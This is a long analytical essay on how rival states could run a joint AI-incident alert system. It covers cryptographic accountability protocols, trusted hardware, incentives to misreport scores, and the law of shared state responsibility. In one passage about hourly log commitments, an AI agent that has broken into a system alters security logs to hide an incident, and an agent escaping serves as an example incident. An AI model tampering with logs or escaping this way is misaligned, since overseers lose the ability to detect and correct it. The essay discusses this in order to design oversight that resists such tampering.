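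These proofs depend on secret random numbers drawn when the system is set up. Anyone who knew all of them could forge a proof, so A and B would both have to contribute some. One setup works for any later program up to a fixed size, so the states could correct "more than 120" to "at least 120" without a new setup.

### Catching a cheat some of the time

Under covert security, a cheat may succeed but has a fixed chance of being caught. Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin describe the usual method in *Black-Box Transformations from Passive to Covert Security with Public Verifiability*. The parties run a protocol k times in parallel, open all but one of the runs for inspection, and use the remaining one. A party that tampers with a single run escapes detection only if that run is the one left unopened, so the chance of catching it is 1 − 1/k, or 90% with ten runs. The parties must open the runs before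 they enter any secrets.

Catching A in this way would not be enough for B to prove the cheating to a forum, because A could stop answering if it saw that B was about to inspect a run in which A had cheated. Damgård and colleagues prevent this with oblivious transfer, which gives B the data for the runs it chooses without revealing to A which ones they are. Both parties then sign the full record. If B finds a false message, it publishes the signed record and the random numbers it used to make its choice. Any third party can use these to recover A's random numbers, recalculate what A should have sent and compare that with what A did send. Baum, Orsini and colleagues mention a related protocol whose certificates of cheating are smaller than 400 bytes.

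That version works only for steps without secret inputs. For the computation itself, each state splits its score into m shares and simulates m participants. B secretly inspects t of A's participants and recalculates their messages, so it catches cheating with probability t/m. Reconstructing the score requires all m shares, so A's score stays secret as long as t is smaller than m.

The argument for covert security is that a participant with a reputation to lose won't risk getting caught cheating. Damgård and colleagues give the example of a large company that regularly performs such computations with its customers. If each act of tampering had an independent 50% chance of being detected, a state that tampered with five alerts would have a 97% chance of getting caught at least once, since 1 − (1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.97. But a state that wanted to falsify one alert during a crisis might think a 50% chance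 of getting caught was worth the risk.

Damgård and colleagues note that a two-party protocol that catches practically every attempt to cheat already counts as covertly secure with public verifiability, because it can treat each attempt as an aborted run. Such a protocol protects B from a false alert, but B may have no certificate to show a forum afterwards unless the designers also add public accountability.

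Covert security can also show that a state did not switch its score after sealing it. *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (Agrawal, Gascón and colleagues, 2021) describes how one party can commit to a value and the other can verify, during the computation, that this value was used. One version detects a switch with a probability of almost 1/2. It runs 60 times faster than the standard check and needs 36 times less communication. A score from 0 to 100 fits into seven binary digits, so speed hardly matters and the states could use a stricter check.

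### Checking every server in public

*Publicly Accountable Robust Multi-Party Computation* (Rivinius, Reisert and colleagues, 2022) presents a protocol that combines several of these guarantees. Participants send encrypted inputs to a group of servers, which turn them into shares and compute the answer together. A public bulletin board holds a commitment to every server's share.

Anyone can add these commitments without opening them. In the earlier example, A held the pieces 612 and 138. Given commitments to both, an observer can calculate a commitment to 750 without learning any of the three numbers. Multiplication takes more work, but the servers can reduce it to addition using random numbers prepared in advance. An observer can therefore follow the whole computation through the commitments and know, at every step, which one each server has to open.

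When A's server announces 641, it has to open its commitment to that value, but the commitment contains 640. The server can't open it to 641, so the verdict is dis(A). Anyone can reach this verdict from the bulletin board, even if all the servers are corrupt. If A and B had together falsified the computation to send other countries a false alert, those countries could catch them. This is the clearest counterexample to the claim that a forum must see the inputs.

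The protocol is also robust, meaning that a limited number of bad servers cannot stop the others from finishing. But robustness comes at the expense of privacy. If there are n servers and any t of them can reconstruct a secret from their shares, t corrupt servers can read the scores, while n − t + 1 can block the answer. For two or three servers this gives:

| Servers (n) | Shares needed (t) | Corrupt servers that can read the scores | Corrupt servers that can block the answer |
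|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

If A and B run one server each, they must choose between a system in which either can read everything and one in which either can block the answer. They would presumably choose the second. If A then blocked an alert, the public check would still identify A, but it would not recover the alert. With a third server in a neutral country and t = 2, neither rival could block the answer alone. But if A persuaded the neutral operator to collude, the two could read B's score. The operator would therefore have some of the power of a human custodian, although it could read nothing by itself.

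Rivinius and colleagues measured their protocol's overhead with three servers and a small neural network that needs about 118,000 multiplications. Once the preparations were complete, the protocol took 11 to 20 times as long as plain SPDZ, depending on network delay. Each server sent 17.5 mebibytes of data per evaluation, compared with 3.6 for SPDZ. The preparations required 2.6 gibibytes, about three times as much as for SPDZ. This overhead could be a serious burden for a company that processes thousands of requests a day, but it would be trivial for two governments that compare two scores once a month.

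More recently, Wang, Dani and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid the trade-off between privacy and robustness. *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* adds a third party that must follow the rules but need not be trusted with the inputs. If one server accuses another of cheating, the third party checks the accusation against the commitments. If the accusation is justified, it releases a key that lets the remaining servers recover the cheating server's share and continue. The protocol identifies every cheating server and can finish even if up to n − 2 servers cheat.

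For two servers, n − 2 is zero. The reason is that if B's server received A's share as well as its own, it could read A's score. So two rivals would again need extra servers, as well as the third party, whose honesty they would have to assume.

*Minimizing the Use of the Honest Majority in YOSO MPC*, a 2026 conference paper by Bhadauria, Chiang and colleagues, presents another way to reduce the need for trust. They explain that a protocol that always delivers an answer needs an honest majority somewhere, but theirs needs one only in a single small committee, which decrypts the result. Other committees do the rest of the work on encrypted data, and each needs only one honest member.

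One method for settling disputes between servers would suit a forum well. Each server commits to a record of all its steps before any dispute arises. If two servers disagree about the result, they compare their records at the halfway point. If the records agree there, the first difference comes later; otherwise, it is at that point or earlier. The servers then repeat the comparison within the half that contains the first difference, and can find the first disputed step among a million in about 20 rounds. The forum has to check only that step to see which server was wrong, and it never sees a score because the data are encrypted.

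Designers are also building digital signature protocols that assign blame in the same way. *LaTSEC* (2026) describes a protocol in which several parties must sign a message jointly, as A and B might sign an alert. If one of them spoils the signature, the protocol names at least one culprit and no honest signers. A signer is named if, for example, it reveals a number that does not match its earlier commitment. The proof assumes that all honest signers receive the same messages.

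### When a state sends nothing

That assumption about delivery matters because a missing message, unlike a false one, may leave no evidence. If B says that A never sent its piece and A says that it did, a judge may be able to conclude only that either A or B misbehaved.

A public bulletin board helps reveal missing messages. Bhadauria and colleagues assign every message a fixed place on the board and a fixed round for posting, so everyone can see if a place is still empty at the deadline. But they assume the board accepts every valid message and shows everyone the same contents.

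Real boards are less dependable, as Rausch, Huber and Küsters (2025) point out in *Verifiable E-Voting with a Trustless Bulletin Board*. Networks lose messages, and dishonest operators can show different readers different lists. The paper presents a voting system that works even if all the board's operators are dishonest. If the operators show readers contradictory lists, cryptographic evidence identifies at least one culprit. But the board may still drop a message, and then there might be no evidence against anyone.

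An empty place on such a board could therefore mean that A failed to post, the operators dropped A's message, or the network lost it. Fenske and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming that every message arrives before its round ends. Two governments could make that assumption more realistic by keeping several independent lines open. They could also agree that a missing message always counts against the sender, but then they would sometimes blame an innocent state.

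When the evidence is complete, the absence of a verdict is also informative. In Graf and colleagues' framework, a goal that a judge protects holds as long as the judge has issued no verdict. Suppose A's clerk enters 80 instead of 30 and A's server then follows the protocol. No judge will blame A, because the alert follows from the scores entered. But B would know that the computation was sound, and that if the alert was false, the fault lay in the scores, the rule or the program.

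### What a chip's signature leaves open

Through attestation, trusted hardware gives B a signed statement of which program a chip is running, but the statement does not identify who misbehaved. If the program's fingerprint in the statement is wrong, B knows that somebody loaded a different program, but that could have been the host, an intruder or a technician who installed an old version by mistake. The states could agree in advance that the host must answer for a wrong fingerprint, but the host's responsibility would then come from the agreement, not the signature.

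A correct fingerprint does not rule out an error either, since both states may have approved a faulty program. Unlike the Stuttgart protocol, attestation alone does not let outsiders follow the computation, so they have to trust that the chip did what its signature implies.

Research published in 2025 showed that a person with physical access to a machine can defeat attestation. Intel and AMD exclude such physical attacks from what their protections are meant to withstand. This may be acceptable to a company that rents computers from a large cloud provider, which guards its buildings and could lose customers if it tampered with the machines. Between rival states, however, the party hosting the machine has physical access to it and is also the party the hardware is supposed to restrain.

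If the machine is in A, A's engineers could work on it for months without witnesses. If they got hold of the signing key, they could run a program that copied B's scores or sent out alerts at will, and still sign the fingerprint of the approved program. B would receive a valid attestation with every false alert, and a forum that relied on those attestations would clear A. If A had not tampered with the machine, it would have trouble proving so, and B could dismiss any inconvenient alert by claiming that A had stolen the key.

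Secure computation does not have this weakness, because each state uses its own computers. The security proofs for the stronger protocols assume that a cheating party fully controls its own machines and can send any message, so A would gain nothing by taking its own server apart. For two rivals with a simple threshold test, this is a strong reason to prefer secure computation, even though trusted hardware is faster.

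Better hardware might narrow the gap. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing AI chips in enclosures with a second processor that checks how they are used. They want all parties to be able to inspect the design, and they want the enclosure to resist tampering even by states. If anyone tried to break in, the device would erase its secrets, including the key it uses to sign statements, and could also disable the chip permanently. They are confident that some version is feasible, but expect that early ones may have to compromise on security.

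Erasing the key would stop A from forging attestations if the device detected the intrusion in time, but it would not show who had interfered. A could blame a power surge or a technician's mistake, and B would know only that a machine in A's custody had stopped sending messages, perhaps just when an alert was due. Petrie and colleagues also want all parties to be able to monitor the supply chain, because if somebody altered the chip before it was sealed, there would be no intrusion for the device to detect.

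The states could instead put the machine in a neutral country, under guards and cameras that both had approved. The guards would never see a score, but a forum could ask them who had entered the building and when, and could hold them responsible if somebody had gained physical access to the chip.

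## False and withheld inputs

Even the strictest protocol can give a false alert when run perfectly. If B enters its true 45 and A enters 80 instead of its true 30, every commitment opens correctly, every proof passes, and a judge checking for departures from the protocol finds none.

Cryptographers would not call this a failure of the protocol, because A could have told the same lie to the imaginary helper they use to define security. Dutta, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Compute, but Verify* that secure computation has traditionally not guaranteed that inputs are genuine.

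The designers could try to define the protocol's goal in terms of the true scores, so that an alert may go out only if those add up to at least 120. The judge would then have to blame someone for A's 80, but the messages it examines contain no evidence of what happened in A's laboratories. It could only guess, and it would eventually blame an honest state.

### Lies, mistakes and ignorance

A missed alert raises the same problem. Suppose A's true score is 85 but A enters 30, B enters 45, and no alert goes out. There are at least three possible explanations for the 30.

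| What happened in A | What A's officials knew | What could bring it to light |
|---|---|---|
| A minister told the clerk to enter 30 | The true score | A witness or a document from the ministry |
| The clerk copied last month's score | The true score was in the files, but nobody compared it with the entry | A second look at the files, which A can take by itself |
| An AI company never reported the incident | Nothing | Evidence from the company, or from outside A |

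In all three cases, B sees only its own 45 and no alert. A forum would want to treat the cases differently. It might condemn the minister, ask for a second clerk, or tell A to make its companies report incidents. If it can't tell the cases apart, a lying minister will claim to have made a mistake or to have known nothing. A government could even prepare the excuse of ignorance in advance by deliberately asking its companies few questions.

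Ignorance mostly leads to missed alerts, because officials can't enter an incident they have never heard of. A false alert is more likely to come from a lie or a mistake, though a company could also exaggerate what happened.

### How Boston's companies corrected their mistakes

The Boston pay study, which collected figures in 2015, 2016 and 2017, had to deal with mistakes that analysts could not see. Each company typed its payroll totals into a spreadsheet in a web browser. The browser added a random number to every figure and sent the disguised figures to a server at Boston University. It also encrypted the random numbers so that only the Boston Women's Workforce Council could read them. The server added up the disguised figures, the council added up the random numbers, and subtracting the second total from the first gave the true total. Neither could see any one company's figures unless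 they colluded.

In *Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application*, Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues (2016) acknowledge that the analysts had to trust the companies to submit valid data, and that one bad entry could make the total useless. If a company entered its payroll in cents instead of dollars, for example, the figure would be a hundred times too large, and nobody could isolate that entry from the sum.

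The designers therefore had the web page warn users about suspicious entries before the figures left the company. A company that noticed an error later could submit new figures to replace the old ones. Sessions usually stayed open for about two weeks, which gave companies time for such corrections, according to *PETs in Practice*, an Open Data Institute case study (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024). The university and the council also trained the participants, and the developers recommend small trial runs, which can use made-up data. These measures help people who want to report their own figures accurately.

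In March 2018, nine companies in a related project used a modified version of the same platform to submit figures on their dealings with minority-owned local businesses. Lapets, Jansen and colleagues report in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* that one company's figure exceeded the platform's limit of 2³² − 1, or about 4.3 billion. The team converted everyone's hidden figures to a larger number range mid-session without opening any of them. It learned only that the company's figure was above the limit, which anyone could have inferred from public earnings reports.

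That repair was possible because the number was too large for the software. A wrong but plausible figure would have gone straight into the total. Lapets, Jansen and colleagues warn that individual mistakes affect the results irreversibly and that recovery is often impossible.

The council's one check on the total was to compare it with other statistics. In its *2023 Annual Report*, it recalls being surprised that its members' figures showed a gender pay gap of 30 cents on the dollar, when the US Department of Labor's figure was 22 cents. The difference alone could not show whether companies had made mistakes or the official figure had missed something. The university team considered the employers' own records more accurate. A and B would have even less information for checking a joint alert, because it is a single yes or no and there is no official figure to compare it with.

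The states could still copy some of Boston's methods. A second official could type in the score independently, and the system could accept corrections for a day before it computed the result. They could not safely allow corrections afterwards, because a state could work out the other's score by repeatedly changing its own entry. A bigger difference is that rival states might have more to gain from lying. The Boston companies had volunteered and the council published only totals, so a company probably had little to gain.

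### When it pays to tell the truth

Whether a participant benefits from lying depends partly on the alert rule. Shoham and Tennenholtz (2005), in *Non-cooperative computation*, study agents who each hold one piece of information and report it, truthfully or not, to a trusted centre. The centre computes a result from the reports and announces it to everyone. Each agent wants above all to know the correct result and, secondarily, wants the others to get it wrong. Their example is a group of biologists who have each deciphered part of a genome. They all need the full sequence, but each would prefer to be the only one to publish it.

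States A and B could have similar preferences, since each wants to be warned and may not mind if its rival is misinformed. Truth-telling is stable if no state can do better by lying while the others tell the truth.

For rules with yes-or-no entries, Shoham and Tennenholtz proved exactly when this holds. Let w be the rule, x one state's entry (1 for a grave incident, 0 for none) and y the entries of all the others. Truth-telling is stable if and only if the rule has neither of two defects:

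- It is dominated if some state has an entry x that settles the result whatever the others enter, so that w(x, y) is the same for every y, although the opposite entry would sometimes give a different result.
- It is reversible if some state can always flip the result by changing its entry, so that w(0, y) = 1 − w(1, y) for every y.

Under a dominated rule, a state with the decisive entry already knows the right answer. It can enter the opposite, ignore the announcement and leave the others misinformed. Under a reversible rule, a state can enter the opposite and then reverse the announced answer to get the right one.

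If a rule has neither defect, a liar has no reliable way to interpret the announcement. Believing it fails if the lie changed the result. Assuming the opposite fails if the lie didn't change the result, which can happen because the rule is not reversible. The liar can't ignore the announcement either, because its own information does not settle the answer.

Three simple alert rules show how much the choice matters.

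| An alert goes out if | Who gains by lying | The lie | The harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two states reports an incident | A state that had an incident | It reports none | A missed alert, if the other state had no incident |
| Both of two states report an incident | A state that had no incident | It reports one | A false alert, if the other state had an incident |
| At least two of three states report an incident | Nobody | None | None |

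Under the first rule, if A has had an incident, it knows that an alert should go out. If A reports nothing, the result depends entirely on B, so A learns whether B had an incident, which it would not have learned by telling the truth. A is never misled, because it already knows the correct result. Under the second rule, if A has had no incident, it knows that no alert is due. By falsely reporting an incident, A can cause a false alert and again learn what B entered.

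With three states and a threshold of two, lying can keep A from learning something it wants to know, which is whether an alert is justified. If A hides an incident, an alert goes out only if both B and C report one. When there is no alert, A can't tell whether neither of them had an incident, and the silence is correct, or one of them did, and there should have been an alert. If A invents an incident, an alert goes out if either B or C reports one, and A can't tell whether the alert is justified.

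For a system with only two states, the theorem implies that only two of the 16 possible rules for combining two yes-or-no entries make truth-telling stable. Neither depends on the entries, since one always raises an alert and the other never does.

Scores from 0 to 100 do somewhat better. Suppose A thinks B could have any score. If A's true score is 19 or less, A knows no alert is due, so it can enter 100 and cause a false alert whenever B enters 20 or more. If A's true score is 20 or more, lying would keep it from learning whether an alert is justified. If A's score is 30, for example, an alert is justified only if B has at least 90. If A enters 80 instead, an alert goes out whenever B enters 40 or more, and A can't tell whether it is justified. A state with the preferences that Shoham and Tennenholtz assume would therefore never enter 80 instead of 30, so anyone in A who did so on purpose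 had different preferences.

Designers could also change the incentives. Shoham and Tennenholtz mention that with numerical entries, announcing the highest or lowest gives agents a reason to lie, but announcing one in between, such as the second highest of five, does not. They also show that small payments can repair a dominated rule if it isn't reversible. Under the rule that one report is enough to trigger an alert, the centre would pay a state for reporting an incident. If the payment was small enough, a state without an incident would not invent one, because its false report would always trigger an alert and it would never learn whether the other state had a real incident. For governments, the payment might be technical help with repairs.

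If incidents in different states tend to occur together, perhaps because their companies use the same flawed software, suitable payments could in theory make honest reporting each state's best choice under any yes-or-no rule. But the centre would have to know the probabilities, and nobody has good figures on how often grave AI incidents coincide.

### States that want something else

The theory assumes that even the slightest risk of getting the wrong answer outweighs any benefit from misleading a rival. Real governments would weigh the risk against the benefit, and they may also care about things the basic theory leaves out.

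McGrew, Porter and Shoham, in *Towards a General Theory of Non-Cooperative Computation*, add two more wishes, to keep one's own information private and to discover other people's, and examine all 24 rankings of the four wishes. The original theorem still holds if agents care most about knowing the correct result. If they rank keeping others ignorant above knowing the result themselves, no yes-or-no rule that depends on every agent's entry makes truth-telling stable.

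A state that fears blame might put its own privacy first. If it cares more about knowing the result than about keeping others ignorant, a rule must also ensure that no state can ever deduce another's entry with certainty. The two-of-three rule fails this test because if C has reported nothing and an alert goes out, C knows that both A and B had incidents. Requiring three reports out of five would pass, because no state could be sure about any particular one of the others. But that rule fails too if governments object to giving away even a slight clue, as they well might.

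None of the four wishes covers a state that cares about how its rival will react to an alert. A might enter a score of 80, hoping that B will suspend the training of its best models. Or it might hide a score of 85 because an alert would lead B to look for the cause. In both cases A would give up an accurate answer to get the reaction it wants, and no rule in this theory would stop it.

If an AI system could spread from one country to the other, each government might want its rival to be well informed, and would then have no reason to tell the lies in the table. But a government has to choose its entry at the start of an incident, when it may not yet know whether the danger will spread.

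### Signed and sealed entries

If incentives can't guarantee honest entries, the states need evidence that the entries are honest. The easiest test is whether an entry has the right form. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes sealed hardware modules that stop the computation if an entry lies outside the declared range. They also prevent a party from giving different values to the two computers that process its entry. Such modules would reject a score of 800 as out of range, but they would accept 80 even if the true score was different.

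A stronger method is to sign data at the source. A monitoring device in a data centre could sign its records of network traffic with a secret key, so that nobody could alter them unnoticed on the way to the ministry. B would have to trust whoever made and installed the device, and A would have to allow it into the data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that in a similar scheme, where AI chips sign statements about their location, anyone who extracted a chip's key could fake its location. The device can record that an agent contacted an outside server, but someone must still judge whether that deserves a severity score of 30 or 85.

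A certifying authority could make this judgement and sign the score. Dutta and colleagues show how to ensure that a party enters the number the authority signed. The party splits its entry into shares and distributes them among all the participants, who jointly produce a zero-knowledge proof that the shares add up to a value with a valid signature. Everyone can check the proof without seeing the value. In a test with three parties and a table of 500 rows and 10 columns, the computation took 33 seconds without signatures. Checking signatures inside the computation raised the total to 273 seconds, while the new method added only 5.7 seconds to the original 33.

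Dutta and colleagues' method needs an honest majority, so two rivals could not use it on their own, but they cite earlier methods for two parties. It is harder to find an authority both states would trust to sign A's scores, since B would have little reason to trust an agency of A's government. If the two states appointed a neutral office to read A's records and sign its scores, that office would be a human custodian, at least for A's data. Even a national agency would improve accountability somewhat, because a named official would have vouched for the scores and a forum could question that official later.

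Requiring signatures on submitted incidents does not stop officials from withholding others. The states could require a signed score every month, including months without incidents. An official who hid an incident would then have to sign a false statement instead of submitting nothing.

Commitments can make it harder to alter records after an incident. Suppose each AI company in A publishes a hash of its security logs every hour, which fixes their contents without revealing them. An agent escapes at noon, and the ministry hears about it that evening. By then the hash of the noon logs is already public. The ministry can still enter a score of 30, but it can't later produce doctored logs that match the hash. This could deter the ministry from lying only if it expected someone to inspect the logs eventually.

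The seals would be of little use if the logs were false from the start. An engineer could switch off the logging, a company could keep a second set of records, and an AI agent that had broken into the system might alter the logs before the hour was up. B would therefore have to trust the people who ran the logging, most of whom would work for the companies.

### What the companies tell the government

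Governments also depend on their AI companies to tell them about incidents. A grave incident may begin on a company's computers, and at first only its staff may know about it. The company might play it down for fear of regulators, lawsuits or losing customers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that some leading AI companies have put less into safety than they had promised and have suppressed whistleblowers. A's ministry could be honest and still enter 30 because a company had understated what happened.

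If the company had to sign its report to the ministry, A could at least show a forum what the company had told it. That would help the forum distinguish a government that lied from one that passed on a false report. The company would then have to answer for the error, probably to a court or regulator in A, though B might doubt that A would be strict with one of its leading firms.

Baker and colleagues discuss how states could check each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI computing. They distinguish between checking that a state has described its declared activities accurately and checking that it has no undeclared ones. Joint alerts involve both tasks, since a state can understate an incident or leave it out. Omissions are harder to detect because B doesn't know where to look.

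Baker and colleagues propose six approaches, three of which use hardware: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure properties such as power use. They expect that states could get around these until much more research is done. The sensors would also be of limited use for incidents, since an agent that breaks into another company's network may use no more power than one doing its job.

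The other three approaches rely on people and could start with little preparation. Employees could report violations through a protected channel, inspectors could interview staff, and intelligence agencies could gather their own evidence. Of the six approaches, only these could readily show what A's officials knew, which separates a lie from a mistake. Whistleblowing is less likely when few people know the secret or when those who know it are loyal, and interviews are less reliable when staff lie well. Intelligence is hard for third parties to verify, and B may be unwilling to reveal its sources to a forum.

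Spot inspections would let the states check entries without opening all the records. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often take the place of verification technology that does not exist yet. If inspectors compared three randomly chosen monthly scores a year with the records behind them, a single false score would have a 25% chance of being in the sample. Both states would have to trust the inspectors to keep what they read confidential, and B would also have to trust that A had shown the inspectors everything. The inspections would not reveal incidents that a company had never recorded.

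A could refuse to let the inspectors in. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation a refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of a violation, and that an agreement could also make the refusal itself a breach. Without seeing any of A's scores, a forum could then hold A to account for refusing. But A might have an honest reason to refuse, such as an unrepaired weakness in its networks. The agreement could let A postpone an inspection for a fixed period, provided A first sealed the relevant records.

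## Which state answers in law for a wrong alert

If an agreement can make A answer for turning inspectors away, it might also make A answer for a wrong alert without anyone having to find out who caused it. Employers in many countries must pay for harm their staff do at work, however careful the employer was. A similar rule between states would challenge the first step of the sceptical argument, that a forum must be able to tell whether an actor caused the error.

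### No breach without a duty

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed a set of general rules on state responsibility in 2001. Under these rules a state is responsible for conduct that meets two conditions:

- Attribution: the conduct, which may be an action or a failure to act, counts as the state's own.
- Breach: the conduct violates one of that state's international obligations.

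*Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with comments* explains that whether an act is wrongful depends first on what the obligation requires. If State A's clerk enters a score of 80 instead of 30 and State B takes a hospital network offline in response, the error is easy to attribute to A because the clerk works for A's government. But under a voluntary channel such as the one Karson and Koh propose, A has promised nothing about its scores, so B probably has no legal claim.

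If a treaty required A to enter the score that its records support, the false entry would be a breach, whether the clerk lied or made a mistake. If the treaty required only reasonable care, a mistake in a well-run office might not be a breach.

The same duty covers some missed alerts. If A's ministry enters a score of 30 when it knows the true score is 85, A breaks the treaty. But if an AI company hid the incident, the 30 matches A's records, and the company's silence does not normally count as A's conduct. A would then be in breach only if the treaty also required it to make companies report. States have no general duty to share news of AI incidents, though the International Court of Justice held in Corfu Channel (1949) that Albania should have warned British ships of mines in its waters.

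A wrong alert may be nobody's legal responsibility. If both states enter true scores and the program applies the wrong threshold, neither has broken the treaty unless the treaty made somebody responsible for supplying a working program.

### Two states acting through one body

A and B might set up a commission to run the machine and issue alerts in both their names. Lawyers would probably call it a joint or common organ, which acts for several states and has no legal personality of its own. Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues explain in *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2020) that such a body's conduct counts as that of every state it acts for. The machine would only be the commission's tool. If A and B had no commission and each ran one server, a closer comparison might be their example of two soldiers from different countries who operate a tank together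 and unlawfully kill a civilian.

The Nauru case shows that a state harmed under a joint authority may be able to sue one of the authority's members alone. Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom governed the Pacific island of Nauru through a joint authority, and phosphate mining ruined much of the land. After independence, Nauru sued only Australia. In 1992 the International Court of Justice let the case proceed, noting that the authority had no legal personality distinct from the three states. The court left open whether Australia would owe all the compensation or only a share, and the two countries settled in 1993 before it decided.

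The Channel Tunnel dispute is more like a missed alert, because it concerned a joint body's failure to act. France and the United Kingdom supervise the tunnel through an Intergovernmental Commission. After France opened a hostel for migrants at Sangatte in 1999, large numbers of people broke into the nearby terminal, hoping to reach England. The tunnel companies counted 50,345 interceptions in 2001. They claimed about £30 million and argued that each government was liable for the whole loss. Britain replied that the companies had to prove a specific breach by Britain. France said it would be impossible to separate the two states' breaches.

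The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Partial Award* (2007) rejected the idea that one state automatically answers for the other's acts. The tribunal noted that the companies had asked for a clause on joint and several liability, which would have let them recover the full amount from either government, and that the governments had refused. But it said both states would be responsible if the commission broke the agreement, because the commission could not act without both states' assent.

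The companies were complaining about inaction, and responsibility for that was harder to assign. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Eurotunnel Arbitration*, the tribunal held both governments liable for failing to prevent the incursions. In *Dissenting Opinion of Lord Millett*, Millett agreed that both had a joint and several duty to take the steps necessary to operate the tunnel, but he thought Britain had no liability over the migrants, except on one point about its rules on removing them. States can therefore agree in advance that they share a duty and still dispute which of them broke it.

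The tribunal also had the advantage that the break-ins were visible and witnesses could describe the fences and the policing. A forum for joint alerts would lack this advantage, because outsiders may not know that anything is missing if A enters 30 when its true score is 85.

These cases would help a third state more than B. Suppose C contributes data to a system that A and B run together, and C shuts down a network because A and B's commission mistakenly issues a false alert. If the commission had a duty to C, C could claim against either A or B. But if B is the victim, the alert is B's act as much as A's. To claim compensation, B would have to show that A broke a separate duty, such as the duty to enter its true score, and B would usually need the hidden records to show that.

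### Sharing responsibility for one loss

Nollkaemper and colleagues wrote their principles because existing law offers little help when several states together cause one injury. The principles are scholars' proposals and do not bind any government. They apply when wrongful acts by several states contribute to an injury whose parts cannot be traced to separate acts. Suppose A and B have true scores of 30 and 45, and owe C a duty to enter those scores and run the agreed program. They could cause C's loss in three ways.

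| Kind of contribution | What A and B do | Why C receives a false alert |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | They enter their true scores, but their commission has set the threshold at 70 instead of 120 | One act, attributable to both states, is enough, because 30 + 45 = 75 |
| Concurrent | A enters 80 and B enters 95 | Either false score would have been enough alone, because 80 + 45 = 125 and 30 + 95 = 125 |
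| Cumulative | A enters 65 and B enters 60 | Only the two false scores together are enough. They add up to 125, but with one true score the sum would be 110 or 90 |

In the concurrent case, A could say that the alert would have gone out without its false entry, and B could say the same. Under the principles, neither escapes responsibility on that ground. Each responsible state must make good the full loss unless its contribution to that loss was negligible, and a state that has paid can seek a share from the others. C could therefore recover its full loss from A, and A would have to seek B's share itself.

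This goes further than the Eurotunnel tribunal, which found no general rule of joint and several liability. *On the Benefit of Reinventing the Wheel* (2020) criticises the principle on single wrongful acts, saying the guidance complicates matters further.

States could avoid some of this uncertainty by drafting what Nollkaemper and colleagues call an indivisible obligation, in which several states promise one result and all keep the promise or all break it, whatever each did. For instance, the European Economic Community and its member states promised 12,000 million European Currency Units in aid to African, Caribbean and Pacific countries. A and B could promise C an alert whenever their true scores add up to at least 120. If no alert came when one was due, both would be in breach, and C would not have to show which had under-reported.

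That would let C avoid the first step of the sceptical argument, but C would still have to show that an alert was due. A rule made in advance can settle who must answer for an error, but not whether there was one. States can avoid that question only by sharing losses from every alert, true or false. Even then, they would have settled who pays without requiring anyone to explain anything. Nollkaemper and Jacobs (2013) listed reliance on arrangements made in advance among "tentative yet unsatisfactory solutions" to the problem of shared responsibility.

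Dutch courts faced a different kind of uncertainty after the Srebrenica massacre of 1995. Dutch peacekeepers did not let about 350 men stay in a UN compound, and Bosnian Serb forces killed them. A district court held the Netherlands fully responsible. The appeal court awarded the relatives 30% of their loss, its estimate of the chance that the men would have survived if they had stayed. The Supreme Court reduced the figure to 10%.

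Nollkaemper and colleagues say this way of dividing responsibility has no equivalent in international law, but a treaty could adopt something like it. If a cryptographic judge could establish only that "A or B misbehaved", each might pay half of C's loss, though an innocent state would then sometimes pay for its rival's cheating.

### Companies and international organisations

A and B might prefer to shift liability to whoever wrote the code, made the chip or ran the machine. A private company's acts do not normally count as a state's own unless the state directed them or gave the company public powers. Any claim against the company would therefore depend on its contract and on national law, and chip makers already disclaim protection against physical attacks.

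*Liability and Western Nonproliferation Assistance to Russia* (Brubaker and Spector, 2003) describes the same liability problem among companies that Western governments paid to make Russian nuclear sites safer. The companies' possible liability far exceeded their profits, so they sought legal protection or kept to low-risk work. Russia had reason to resist giving that protection. In 1995, for example, the United States supplied it with nuclear materials accounting software that contained a flaw the supplier did not know about.

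Civilian nuclear power has better-developed rules. They typically assign liability clearly, limit what private operators must pay, and fund compensation through insurance, public funds or pools that many operators pay into. A and B could similarly make one operator pay first for software and hardware faults, up to a fixed limit, and require it to carry insurance. The insurer would have a reason to demand tests before the machine went into use. But insurers might struggle to set a price, because nobody has operated such a system or knows how often it would fail.

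The states could also give the machine to an international organisation with its own legal personality. That organisation would then answer for the program, while A would still answer for its own false entries. The UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) do not cover this arrangement, because one article leaves open both an organisation's responsibility and a state's responsibility for the organisation's conduct. The International Law Commission adopted separate articles on organisations in 2011, but these do not make a state responsible merely because it is a member. Unless A and B promised to fund any compensation, C might win a claim against an organisation that could not pay.

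### The warning centre that never opened

The United States and Russia tried to set up a joint warning body. In January 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a research rocket launched by Norwegian and American scientists for a possible nuclear attack. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin before the operators saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

In September 1998, Presidents Boris Yeltsin and Bill Clinton agreed to share data on missile launches. The Clinton Library's *Joint Data Exchange Center and Shared Early Warnings* recounts that talks stopped the following spring because Russia objected to NATO's air campaign during the Kosovo crisis. The two sides came together again because they feared computer failures at the turn of the millennium. For nearly four weeks, 18 Russian military personnel worked with Americans at a temporary centre in Colorado, and the trial went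 well.

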